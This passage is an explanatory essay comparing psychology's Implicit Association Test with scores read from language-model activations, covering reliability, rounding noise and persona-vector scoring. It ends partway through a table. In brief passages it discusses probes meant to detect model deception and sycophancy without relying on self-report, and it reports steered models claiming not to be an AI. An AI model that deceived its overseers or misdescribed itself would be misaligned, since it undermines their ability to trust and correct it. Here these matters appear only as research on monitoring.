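# Where the comparison between indirect measures of human attitudes and readouts of neural network activations breaks down

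## What are indirect measures, and why are model activations compared with them?

An indirect measure is a psychological test in which researchers infer an attitude or trait from how a person performs a task, without asking the person to state it. A direct measure, also called self-report, asks the person, for example in a questionnaire. The best-known indirect measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which compares how fast people sort words or pictures under two pairings of categories. Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced it in 1998. In *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) count more than 3,000 peer-reviewed articles that have used it.

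Researchers who study large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have arrived at a similar idea. A model can fill in a personality questionnaire, but its answers may be a poor guide to what it does. To produce each word of those answers, the model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and researchers can use them to calculate a score for a trait without asking the model about that trait. This looks a lot like what psychologists do with reaction times. More than twenty-five years of argument over what the IAT measures should make people careful about activations too if the two methods are closely alike, but some of that caution may be misplaced if they are not.

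### Why psychologists wanted more than questionnaires

A questionnaire works only if people know their own attitudes and are willing to report them. Someone who dislikes a group may not want to admit it, and may instead tick the egalitarian answer because it is more respectable. Psychologists call this social desirability bias.

People may also be unaware of their own attitudes. Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick (2022), in *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures*, give the example of people who phoned the police about a Black person waiting for a friend at a Starbucks or moving into an apartment. Anyone who describes such a call as implicit bias assumes that the caller would not have phoned about a white person and did not know that race made the difference. If both assumptions are right, even an honest caller would deny the bias on a questionnaire.

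In 1995, Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji reviewed early work on indirect measures of attitudes, stereotypes and self-esteem. They concluded that perhaps the biggest remaining challenge was to make such methods efficient enough to assess differences between individuals. The IAT was Greenwald's attempt to do this.

### How the IAT works

*DscoreApp* (Epifania, Anselmi and Robusto, 2020) describes the procedure with a harmless example, flowers and insects. Pictures of flowers and insects, and words with a good or bad meaning, appear on a screen one at a time. The participant sorts each one by pressing a left or right key. The procedure has seven blocks of trials.

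| Block | Left key | Right key | Used in the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flowers | Insects | No |
| 2 | Good | Bad | No |
| 3 (short) | Flowers and good | Insects and bad | Yes |
| 4 (long) | Flowers and good | Insects and bad | Yes |
| 5 | Insects | Flowers | No |
| 6 (short) | Insects and good | Flowers and bad | Yes |
| 7 (long) | Insects and good | Flowers and bad | Yes |

In the four scored blocks, each key stands for two categories, and pictures alternate with words. Someone who likes flowers and dislikes insects should find blocks 3 and 4 easy, because flowers share the left key with good words and insects share the right key with bad words. In blocks 6 and 7, insects share a key with good words, and the same person will usually respond more slowly. Greenwald and colleagues class the test as indirect because participants only sort items into categories and are never asked their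 opinion of insects.

The usual score, D, measures the slowing relative to the spread of the participant's response times. For example, an invented participant might average 820 milliseconds in block 3 and 1,010 in block 6, with a standard deviation (the typical spread) of 380 milliseconds across all the trials in those two blocks. These short blocks give (1,010 − 820) / 380 = 0.50. The long blocks, with averages of 740 and 880 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 350, give (880 − 740) / 350 = 0.40. D is the average of the two results, 0.45. It is positive because the participant was faster when flowers shared a key with good words, which the scorer reads as a preference for flowers. Project Implicit, the website where anyone can take an IAT, labels a result "slight" from 0.15, "moderate" from 0.35 and "strong" from 0.65, so this one is moderate.

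Dividing by the standard deviation matters because some people are slow at everything, and their larger gaps would otherwise make them look more biased. If a participant took exactly twice as long on every trial, the gaps would double to 380 and 280 milliseconds, but the standard deviations would double too, so D would still be 0.45.

Other scoring rules deal with careless or confused responding. Scorers discard any trial longer than ten seconds, and they exclude any participant who responded in under 300 milliseconds on more than 10% of trials, since such people are usually pressing keys without doing the task. Errors add to the recorded time. In some versions the clock runs until the participant presses the right key, while in others the scorer replaces the time of the wrong response with the block's average for correct responses plus a penalty, such as 600 milliseconds. If that average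 is 740 milliseconds, an error counts as 1,340.

Researchers also dispute what a score of zero means. Greenwald and the other inventors took equal speed in the two pairings to mean no preference. Hart Blanton and other critics calculated that the neutral point on the race version should be about half a standard deviation higher. If so, the usual scoring overstates by about 30% the share of people who prefer white to Black. Greenwald and colleagues answered with a meta-analysis of 36 studies and 9,808 respondents. It tested a prediction that should fail unless a score of zero means no difference, and the prediction held almost exactly. This is decent evidence for the inventors' interpretation, though it depends on the theory that supplies the prediction.

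### Two meanings of "implicit"

The test's name has caused much trouble because psychologists use "implicit" in two ways. The word can describe a measure that gets at an attitude indirectly, or a mental process or representation that works automatically or outside awareness. Greenwald and colleagues recommend using it to describe the measure. They point out that researchers can easily agree on whether a test asks people for their attitudes, but find it much harder to agree on how far a test taps automatic processes.

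The use of "implicit" to describe a process comes from memory research in the 1980s, when psychologists used indirect tests to show that people's past experience affected their performance even when they could not recall it. By the early 1990s, critics had shown that conscious and unconscious processes can both affect either kind of test, so indirect tests cannot be assumed to measure only unconscious processes, or direct tests only conscious ones. Jan De Houwer and colleagues still defended the older meaning in 2009, arguing that "implicit" is best understood as a synonym for "automatic".

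According to Gawronski (2019), the confusion persists because an indirect test does not require people to be aware of the attitude it measures, and this is mistaken for evidence that they are unaware of it. The test does not require awareness because people are not asked about the attitude, but they may still be aware of it. Gawronski and colleagues report that most people who take the IAT soon notice that they are slower and make more mistakes in one of the pairings. *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* cites studies in which people predicted their own IAT results with high accuracy, which would be strange if the test measured something they were unaware of.

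Gawronski and colleagues also object to defining "implicit" as "indirect". They list 21 instruments that psychologists conventionally call implicit, and observe that many other tests avoid self-report but nobody calls them implicit. Their complaint about the word "implicit" is fair, but it doesn't undermine the word "indirect", which describes a test's procedure and implies nothing about what goes on in the test-taker's mind.

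### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge any measure, direct or indirect, partly by its reliability, the degree to which it gives the same score when nothing relevant has changed. They can give the same people the test twice and correlate the results (test–retest reliability), or split a single sitting into parts and see whether the parts agree (internal consistency). With the IAT, a researcher can check internal consistency by correlating scores from the short blocks with those from the long blocks across many participants. For IATs, Greenwald and colleagues cite averages of .50 for test–retest reliability and .80 for internal consistency, where 1 is perfect agreement.

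Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the attribute it is named after. A bathroom scale that shows the same figure every morning is reliable, but it is not a valid measure of honesty. Construct validity has been the hardest question for the IAT, partly because the simplest interpretation of a score assumes process purity, meaning that the score reflects only one mental process. This assumption is usually false. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts behaviour outside the test. A measure can have one kind of validity without the other. Its scores may predict behaviour for reasons unrelated to the attribute they are named after, and a good measure of an attitude may predict little because the attitude itself has little effect on behaviour.

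### From activations to a trait score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the numbers using a fixed set of calculations that also draw on earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and the numbers at each layer are called activations. Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model used in many of these studies, has 28 layers, so a researcher who runs it can save 28 lists of activations for every token.

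A list of numbers is also a point in space, with one dimension for each number, and this is what makes a trait score possible. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that a model had only two activations per token. A researcher instructs it to be warm, asks it some questions, and averages the activations over its answers. The average is (6, 3). The researcher then instructs the model to be cold, asks the same questions, and gets an average of (3, −1). The trait direction for warmth is the difference between the two:

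(6, 3) − (3, −1) = (3, 4)

This arrow has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 25, and dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, namely (0.6, 0.8). Now the model answers a new question, with no instruction about warmth, and the average of its activations is (5, 1). To get the trait readout, the researcher projects this point on the direction, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up:

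5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 3.8

The same calculation gives 6.0 for the warm average and 1.0 for the cold average. The midpoint is 3.5, so the new answer falls slightly on the warm side.

The score of 3.8 can be interpreted only against those two reference points. Zero is not neutral here, because it lies further out than the cold average. The dispute over the IAT's zero point therefore also arises for readouts, where the problem is more basic because the formula does not even suggest a neutral point. The projection also discards a lot of information. A quite different answer, with activations at (1, 4), would also score 1 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.8, because the readout measures only how far a point lies along one line.

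Real studies follow the same steps in more dimensions. In *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025) built directions for the six traits of HEXACO, a personality model that includes agreeableness and conscientiousness. For each trait, they wrote 200 pairs of contrasting texts and subtracted the mean activations for the low-scoring side from the mean for the high-scoring side. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes a direction for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. The researchers had another model rate every answer for altruism from 0 to 100, and kept only the pairs in which the altruistic version scored at least 50 and its opposite scored less than 50. They chose layer 20 because the effects there were stable and easy to interpret.

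In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) made directions for four states, including happy versus sad and impulsive versus planning, in eight models. They also subtracted one average from the other, but then scaled each coordinate by how much it varied within the two sets of answers. They chose the layer where the direction best separated 40 texts not used to build it. They call the result a probe, the general term for a small classifier or linear function fitted to read a property from activations. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) uses probes for deception and sycophancy, and the score is again a projection. Developers would like to detect deception without relying on what the model says about itself.

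All these researchers had to choose which instructions or texts to contrast, which layer to use, and which tokens to average over. The readout depends on these choices much as an IAT score depends on the words, pictures and scoring rules.

### Tests that copy the IAT in a prompt

Some researchers have adapted the IAT more literally for language models by turning it into a written task. These tests measure only what the model writes, but people easily confuse them with readouts because both are called "implicit".

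The best-known example comes from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They studied models that do well on ordinary bias tests. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, correctly chose "not enough info" on 98% of a standard set of ambiguous questions about social groups. The prompt in their LLM Word Association Test gives the model two names or group labels, say Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, say half about weddings and half about offices. The model has to write one of the two names after each word. The bias score is the share of words assigned to Julia that are about weddings, plus the share of words assigned to Ben that are about offices, minus 1. If five of Julia's seven words are about weddings and five of Ben's seven are about offices, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. A complete split along stereotyped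 lines scores 1, and no association scores 0.

In one run with the labels "black" and "white", GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to white and all eight unpleasant words to black. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found stereotyped associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tried. They designed the test for commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect, so it does not use activations. They compared it with a measure that uses embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words and sentences. Because they could not access GPT-4's own embeddings, they used two separate OpenAI embedding models instead. The two measures correlated at 0.36 over single prompts and at 0.72 once the researchers averaged the prompts for each stereotype. This suggests that what a model writes is related to what a related model represents internally, but only weakly on any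 one prompt.

Bai and colleagues warn against equating their score with an IAT score, since the IAT relies on reaction times and their test relies on openly chosen words. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) reports a similar test of 24 models and states that models have no genuine response latencies and that the scores are best read as explicit associations between word meanings. A forward pass goes through the same layers whether a pairing is easy or hard, so its duration doesn't measure the difficulty of the pairing.

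Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, gave the written version to forty Dutch speakers. The participants matched words with names, some of which suggested a migration background. Half of the words were standard Dutch and half were Straattaal, a street variety of Dutch with many words from migrants' languages. The average bias score was 0.84, and in 100 of the 160 completed tests, participants matched all the Straattaal words with one group of names and all the standard Dutch words with the other. Oldenhof and colleagues conclude that people had probably spotted the rule and applied it on purpose rather than responding automatically.

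In people, IAT scores correlated only weakly with direct ratings of the same association (0.19). In the models Oldenhof and colleagues studied, the written test and the direct ratings correlated at 0.58, even when the prompt didn't name the groups. They suggest that both tests draw on the same learned associations in a model, and that "implicit" can describe only the method when the subject is a model. That seems right on this evidence. An IAT given as a prompt is an indirect measure of a model's output and doesn't show the processing that produces it.

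### The comparison and the cautions

The comparison worth testing, then, is between indirect measures and readouts. A model's self-report corresponds to a questionnaire, and a trait readout corresponds to the IAT. Martorell and Bianchi collected both a self-report and a readout at every turn of a conversation. They had the model rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9, and they computed the score of the matching probe.

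The two methods also share a motive. Like psychologists in the 1990s, researchers who study language models have reason to doubt self-reports and want measures that don't rely on them. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) traces a line of work that gives language models standard personality inventories and derives a trait profile from the answers. According to *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), a profile describes a model only if it stays the same across different items, framings and tasks, and earlier studies had already found that models' answers shift with small changes to the prompt. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) describes models that endorse thinking before acting but then often recommend impulsive actions.

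The IAT depends on something the participant does, pressing keys, while a readout needs no task performance. By a strict definition, a readout is therefore not an indirect measure, although both avoid asking about the trait. Resembling the IAT is also a weak recommendation for a readout, because leading experts on indirect measures have come to prefer self-reports. Corneille and Gawronski (2024), in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures*, argue that self-reports are most often the better option for people. Corneille and Gawronski (2025), in *Reply to 'Temporal stability in measurements matters only for stable constructs'*, add that the evidence they reviewed shows that implicit measures do not capture unconscious attitudes. They limit the argument to the IAT and related measures and do not extend it to every test based on response times.

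A defender of readouts can reply that activations differ from reaction times in three important ways. Researchers can record activations completely and almost without noise, whereas a key press is a single, noisy trace of the participant's mental processes. They can also change activations experimentally, by adding a direction while the model runs (steering) or removing one (ablation), and observe the effect on the output. Finally, they can copy a model and test it any number of times from exactly the same starting state, which is impossible with a person.

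Psychology's experience with indirect measures supplies seven cautions against which to test these differences:

- Scores may be noisy, so that they vary although nothing relevant has changed.
- The meaning of a score may be unclear, because more than one process can produce it.
- A score may reflect knowledge of an association, such as a common stereotype, and people may mistake it for endorsement.
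- A score may correlate with a behaviour although what it measures does not cause that behaviour.
- A score may predict behaviour outside the test only weakly.
- Measuring may change the thing measured, an effect known as reactivity.
- Findings about the people or models in a study may not hold for others.

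## How noisy is a trait readout?

A test–retest reliability of .50, the average for IATs, describes how well the test puts a group of people in the same order twice. To see how far to trust one person's score, psychologists use the standard error of measurement:

SEm = SD × √(1 − r)

Here SD is the standard deviation of scores across people, and r is the test's reliability. About 95% of the time, a person's score should fall within 1.96 SEm of the average they would get over many sittings.

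Suppose IAT scores have a standard deviation of 0.40 and a reliability of .50. The SEm is then 0.40 × √0.50 = 0.28, and the interval extends about 0.55 on either side of the score. For the invented participant who scored 0.45 on flowers and insects, it runs from −0.10 to 1.00, or from a slight preference for insects to a very strong one for flowers. Halving the width of the interval would require a reliability of .875.

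### Error bars for one person

The formula gives everyone an interval of the same width, although some people respond much more consistently than others. Cummins and Hussey (2025), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, estimated a separate interval for each person by bootstrapping. They drew a new set of trials at random from a participant's own trials, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and recomputed the score. They repeated this 2,000 times. The spread of the 2,000 scores shows how much the result depends on which trials happened to be included.

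Cummins and Hussey compared six indirect measures: the IAT, two variants (the Brief IAT and the Single-Target IAT), the affect misattribution procedure, the go/no-go association task and evaluative priming. Their data came from visitors to the Project Implicit website who had taken tests about race, politics or self-esteem. Between 6,000 and 7,300 people had completed each measure. For the race IAT, they also calculated the intervals at the scores where Project Implicit's labels begin.

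| Score (D) | Project Implicit's label | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −0.38 to 0.38 |
| 0.15 | Slight | −0.21 to 0.51 |
| 0.35 | Moderate | 0.02 to 0.68 |
| 0.65 | Strong | 0.36 to 0.94 |

So a "moderate" score could mean almost no bias or a strong one. Cummins and Hussey report that Project Implicit no longer gives visitors such verdicts.

The IAT was still the best of the six. The share of people whose interval excluded the neutral point was 12 percentage points higher for the IAT than for the Brief IAT, 49 points higher than for the affect misattribution procedure and 58 points higher than for evaluative priming. Evaluative priming therefore detected a bias in at most 42% of people. Cummins and Hussey also checked how often each test could tell two people apart. The share of pairs that could be told apart was 14 points higher for the IAT than for the Brief IAT and 42 points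 higher than for evaluative priming.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because resampling the trials from one sitting doesn't measure how much a person's score would change on another day. With the same standard deviation of 0.40, the IAT's internal consistency of .80 gives an interval of plus or minus 0.35, close to what Cummins and Hussey found. Its test–retest reliability gives a wider interval of plus or minus 0.55. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) describe indirect measures as often adequately reliable within one occasion but unstable over time.

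Taking several tests in one session helps reduce the noise within that session. *Individual Differences in Implicit Bias can be Measured Reliably* describes three studies in which a total of 960 people took several IATs in the same session, and recommends combining the results. A difference between days is harder to interpret, because it may be noise or a real shift in the person's attitude with their mood or what they had just been reading. Psychologists can't check by retesting the person in the state they were in on the first day.

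### Why the same text can give different activations

A forward pass has no random step. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe it as a sequence of numerical operations that gives the same result whenever the model, the text and the numerical conditions are the same. In practice the numerical conditions often differ, and the result can then change slightly because computers round numbers.

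A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different answers for 1,000 + 4 + 4, depending on the order in which it adds the numbers. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 leaves it at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,000 + 8 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

Number formats used in practice keep more digits but have the same problem. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two different orders. The results differ in bfloat16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models, but match in float32, which uses twice as many bits.

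*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He on the blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the changes in order between runs to the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Each core of a graphics processor (GPU) can do a whole sum by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one long sum between several cores and combine the parts afterwards. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different activations depending on how busy the server is. Another common explanation is that the GPU's cores finish their share of the work at unpredictable times. Horace He argues that this is wrong for language models, because a GPU that repeats exactly the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same answer each time.

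These differences are tiny, but they can change what the model writes. He asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model set to choose the most probable token at every step. It gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which the model gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 and "New York City" in eight. He then switched to batch-invariant calculations, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, batch-invariant calculations slowed a job from 26 seconds to 42.

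A small rounding difference can change which token a model picks when two are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the runs continued with different words. Over a long chain of reasoning, the results can differ widely. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across 12 hardware and batch settings with bfloat16, but did not vary with float32.

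### How much rounding changes a readout

Nearly all of this concerns what models write, but Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how rounding affects probes. The study ran three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with batches of 4, 8 and 16 texts in float32, bfloat16 and float16. Khatri recorded activations at four depths in each model and at four token positions (the last token of the prompt and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens). The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri trained 768 probes, each under one configuration, and tested each one under the others.

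When Khatri used float32 and changed only the batch size, none of the 201,960 verdicts changed. Across all changes of batch size and number format, 0.076% of verdicts at the end of the prompt changed. In bfloat16, changing the batch size typically shifted the activations by about 1% of their length, which was seldom enough to move a text across a probe's boundary.

More verdicts changed once the models had started writing, with 2.8% changing at the 20th generated token. By that point, changing the batch size in bfloat16 had given a quarter of the texts a different token. Most of the changed verdicts came from texts where the two runs had produced different words. In those texts 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with only 0.15% where the words matched. It seems fair to count the effect of different words as a change in the probe's input and not as noise in the readout.

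Khatri also shows that an average can hide such changes. At the 20th token, the probes' accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points, about a ninth of the share of verdicts that had changed. Flips in one direction (6,671) almost cancelled flips in the other (6,813). A developer who checks only overall accuracy would miss most of these changes. Similarly, a stable average IAT score for a country is little evidence that individuals got the same score twice.

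The correlation between two runs' scores, which allows a rough comparison with the IAT, was 1.000 at the end of the prompt and .961 at the 20th generated token. By the formula for the SEm, .961 gives an interval of ±0.39 standard deviations, while the IAT's .50 gives ±1.39. This comparison favors the probes, because spam and ordinary messages are very different, and large differences between texts raise the correlation. A warmth readout that has to separate two fairly friendly answers would look less reliable with the same amount of rounding error. Even so, given the correlation of 1.000 at the end of the prompt, rounding error there would have to grow a lot to be as serious as the IAT's noise.

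The study is limited by its small models, two easy tasks, and batches much smaller than those on commercial servers. Khatri expects probes for dangerous behaviour to be more sensitive, since their cases are harder and lie closer to the boundary. The recordings can also fail outright. Gemma's activations were too large for float16 to represent, so 80% of the stored data for that combination was unusable. Such a failure is obvious, whereas an IAT score distorted by a few slow key presses looks like any other score.

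Rounding matters more when researchers steer a model hard. In the Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, the researchers pushed single neurons up or down, asked the model "Who are you?" and had it choose the most probable token every time. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when only the batch changed. The gist changed less often than the wording. Of 580 replies in which the model had clearly claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, 536 reproduced when rerun in three batch layouts. About one in thirteen did not, so it is worth rerunning any striking reply from a steered model before drawing conclusions from it.

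Arithmetic therefore adds little error to a readout, and researchers can remove most of that error by using float32 or batch-invariant calculations. A readout can also vary because the model samples its words at random, or because the researcher puts the model in a different situation.

### Random choice of words

Chatbots usually draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal illustrate this with a customer-service agent that has four possible next steps. It looks up the order with probability 0.637, passes the case to a human with 0.202, asks for clarification with 0.142 and refuses the request with 0.019. About one run in fifty therefore starts with a refusal, and the text and activations that follow differ from those in other runs. Any readout that averages over the tokens of an answer depends on which answer the model happened to produce.

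Researchers can reduce this noise by averaging many answers to each question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of question and a part from sampling different answers to the same question. Suppose a warmth readout has a variance of 4 between questions and 12 between answers to the same question. With one answer per question, the total variance is 16. Averaging 12 answers per question cuts the sampling part to 12 / 12 = 1 and the total to 5. With thousands of answers per question, the total gets close to 4, but it can't go lower because extra answers don't reduce the variance between questions.

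Averaging many answers is practical with a model because generating each one takes little compute. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) built its trait directions from 2,400 answers for each side of each of 240 traits. If those answers were independent, the sampling error of their average would be about one forty-ninth of the error of a single answer. It would be impractical for a person to take the IAT 2,400 times, and they would get bored, tired and practised along the way.

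Researchers can also avoid sampling altogether. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, for one version of its trait directions. Another option is to record the activations while the model reads a finished text. For monitoring, Khatri similarly recommends processing the generated text again under fixed conditions before applying the probe.

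A very high correlation between repeated runs is easy to misread. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire for language models on which the models' average scores barely changed between runs, with correlations of at least .965. The paper calls this fundamentally different from human test–retest reliability, because memory, mood and context add noise when people retake a test. Each run starts the model from the same blank conversation, so the result shows that the models answer those prompts consistently, but not how they would answer after an hour of talking about something else.

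### The prompt and the situation

Psychologists have a theory for separating these things. Latent state–trait theory divides a person's behaviour into a trait, a state and error. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, write it as

Y = τ + s(X) + ε

where τ is the person's stable level, s(X) is the response to the situation X, and ε is noise. Someone may be fairly talkative in general (τ), quieter than usual at a funeral (s(X)), and a little more or less talkative for no reason that anyone can identify (ε).

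Trait-related behaviour depends heavily on the situation. According to Harry and Feng, personality research finds that most of its variation occurs within the same person from one moment to the next, not between people. They cite a study of Reddit posts in which 72 to 74% of the variance across 26 trait dimensions was within persons, although that figure includes some measurement noise. When a person's IAT score changes from one month to the next, we can't tell from the score whether s(X), ε or both changed.

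Researchers can make ε almost zero with a readout, which makes it much easier to see how large s(X) is. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They worked mainly with the largest Gemma 3 model and fitted a direction that separates factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then put a conversation before the questions and recorded the activations again.

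In one test, Lampinen and colleagues told the model it was "opposite day" and gave a couple of examples of reversed answers. Within a few turns, false answers scored as more factual than true ones. A direction for ethics flipped in the same way. The researchers suspected that their factuality direction might be tracking which answer the model was supposed to give, so they fitted a new one that also had to work on opposite day. They tested it on a conversation about whether the model was conscious and on another in which the model described the power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. Scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but scores for questions about the conversation's topic reversed.

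Neither rounding nor sampling can explain this result. The researchers replayed scripts that the model had not written and recorded activations on answers they had supplied, so every word was fixed and only the earlier conversation differed. Factuality is not a personality trait, and some trait directions may be steadier, but readouts closer to traits also move. In the conversations that Martorell and Bianchi studied, the wellbeing score fell by 0.63 standard deviations between the first turn and the tenth, and the impulsivity score rose by 0.64. After the first turn, the probes could still separate conversations in which the model had been instructed to take opposite roles, so they had not stopped working.

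A score that shifts over ten turns of conversation may be accurate if it is meant to describe the model's current state, since the conversation may have changed that state. If the score is meant to describe a lasting trait, the shift is error, and recording the activations more exactly won't reduce it.

Researchers can restart a model from the same point and change one thing at a time, which they can't do with people taking the IAT, because participants remember earlier tests. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses a design that could be adapted for readouts. To measure the effect of sampling, the researchers asked each question ten times in the same words with different random seeds. To measure the effect of wording, they switched sampling off and asked each question in 30 different ways.

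Averaging over wordings then removes some of the remaining variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cautions that all the wordings must measure the same thing. It also warns that the effects of some choices, such as the scoring method and the temperature setting (which controls how random the sampling is), don't average out however many prompts a researcher uses. These effects shrink only if the researcher tries several options, and otherwise the researcher should report how much the result depends on them. The same seems to apply to the choice of layer and contrasting texts for a readout. Some researchers try to build stability into the score itself, as in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), which estimates personality from activations.

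Moving a model from one job to another, however, is a much bigger change than rewording a question, and averaging over jobs raises a problem that more data can't solve. A person's ordinary week provides a natural mix of situations, but one model may write code for one customer and comfort lonely people for another. Suppose its warmth readout averages 1.5 when it writes code and 5.5 when it acts as a companion. If half the test prompts come from each setting, its average warmth is 3.5. If nine in ten are about code, it is 1.9. Both figures could be precise, and they would differ only because of the researcher's choice of prompts.

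## If every activation can be recorded, has the trait been observed?

When psychologists disagree about what an IAT score reflects, they can always appeal to a mental process that nobody recorded. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) lists similar explanations that neuroscientists tend to give when their data don't explain an animal's behaviour, such as input from an unrecorded brain region or a change in the animal's state. These explanations aren't available for an artificial network, because an experimenter can record every unit and every connection at once, under any conditions. Neuroscientists can't do this even with the tiny worm *C. elegans*.

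*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison between neuroscience and the study of language models. The best recordings from mice cover up to a million neurons at a time, and neurons in the cortex are noisy, so many of neuroscience's methods exist to cope with missing and unreliable data. Researchers who study a language model can record every activation and every weight (the fixed numbers the model learned in training) without noise. The paper describes the study of language models as, in a sense, an ideal neuroscience.

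Defenders of readouts have a strong argument here. Whatever makes a model write like an extravert must work through its weights and activations, because nothing else in the model could produce its text. Researchers can save all of them. If the model is extraverted, everything that makes it so is already in their files, and any failure to find it must be a fault in their analysis.

The argument is sound, but recording data that contains the trait is different from observing the trait. Lindsay herself concludes that recording technology was never the only bottleneck, and warns that complex systems are hard to understand but easy to find stories in. For one token at one layer, researchers save a list of several thousand numbers, none of them labeled "extraversion". To get an extraversion score from the list, they must choose prompts, decide which answers count as extraverted, pick a layer and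 set a scale.

### From activations to a score out of 100

Ma, Zhang and Weng make these choices unusually explicit in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They call their method Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI). For extraversion, it works like this:

1. A language model writes pairs of instructions, one asking for an outgoing persona and the other for a reserved one. It also writes open questions, such as how one would spend a free evening.
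2. The model under study answers the questions three times, under the outgoing instruction, the reserved instruction and a neutral one. The researchers average its activations over each set of answers.
3. Another language model acts as judge and rates the outgoing and reserved answers for extraversion from 0 to 100. It does not rate the neutral answers.
4. The researchers calculate how far the neutral average lies along the line from the reserved average to the outgoing one. The result is a weight, w, where 0 means level with the reserved average and 1 means level with the outgoing average.
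5. The final score lies the same proportion of the way between the judge's two ratings.

If r, o and n are the average activations for the reserved, outgoing and neutral answers, and R and O are the judge's average ratings of the reserved and outgoing answers, then

w = (n − r)·(o − r) / (o − r)·(o − r)

score = R + w × (O − R)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, as in the projection for warmth. Suppose again that a model has only two activations per token, with a reserved average of (3, −1), an outgoing average of (6, 3) and a neutral average of (5, 0). Then n − r is (2, 1) and o − r is (3, 4), so w = (6 + 4) / (9 + 16) = 0.4. If the judge gives the reserved answers 10 and the outgoing answers 90, the model's extraversion score is 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 42. A judge with different standards might give 30 and 95, and the score would be 30 + 0.4 × 65 = 56. The activations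 are the same in both cases, but the score moves from the introverted half of the scale to the extraverted half.

The score depends just as much on the instructions. Suppose the researchers write a more forceful outgoing instruction, which moves the outgoing average to (9, 7), twice as far from the reserved one. The neutral average has not moved, but w falls to 0.2. The judge already gave the outgoing answers 90 and can't go much higher, so say it now gives them 95. The score drops from 42 to 10 + 0.2 × 85 = 27.

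Like the warmth readout, the weight doesn't depend on distance from the line. A neutral average of (9, −3) would also give a weight of 0.4, though it is six units off the line, more than the distance between the original outgoing and reserved averages. It would be odd to describe such a model as two-fifths of the way from reserved to outgoing. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that neutral answers may not lie on the line. They also limit the weight to between 0 and 1, so the method can't show that a model is more outgoing by default than when it is told to be outgoing.

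The method is very stable, however. Ma and colleagues tested three small models with ten sets of prompts and compared PVNI with two standard questionnaires and with a judge's ratings of the models' open-ended answers. PVNI had the smallest standard deviation for every trait in every model. These are the results for extraversion, with the standard deviation across the ten sets:

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
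|---|---|---|---|
| PVNI | 42.9 ± 2.5 | 51.0 ± 1.3 | 60.2 ± 5.9 |
| 50-item questionnaire | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 57.5 ± 9.8 | 75.0 ± 11.2 |
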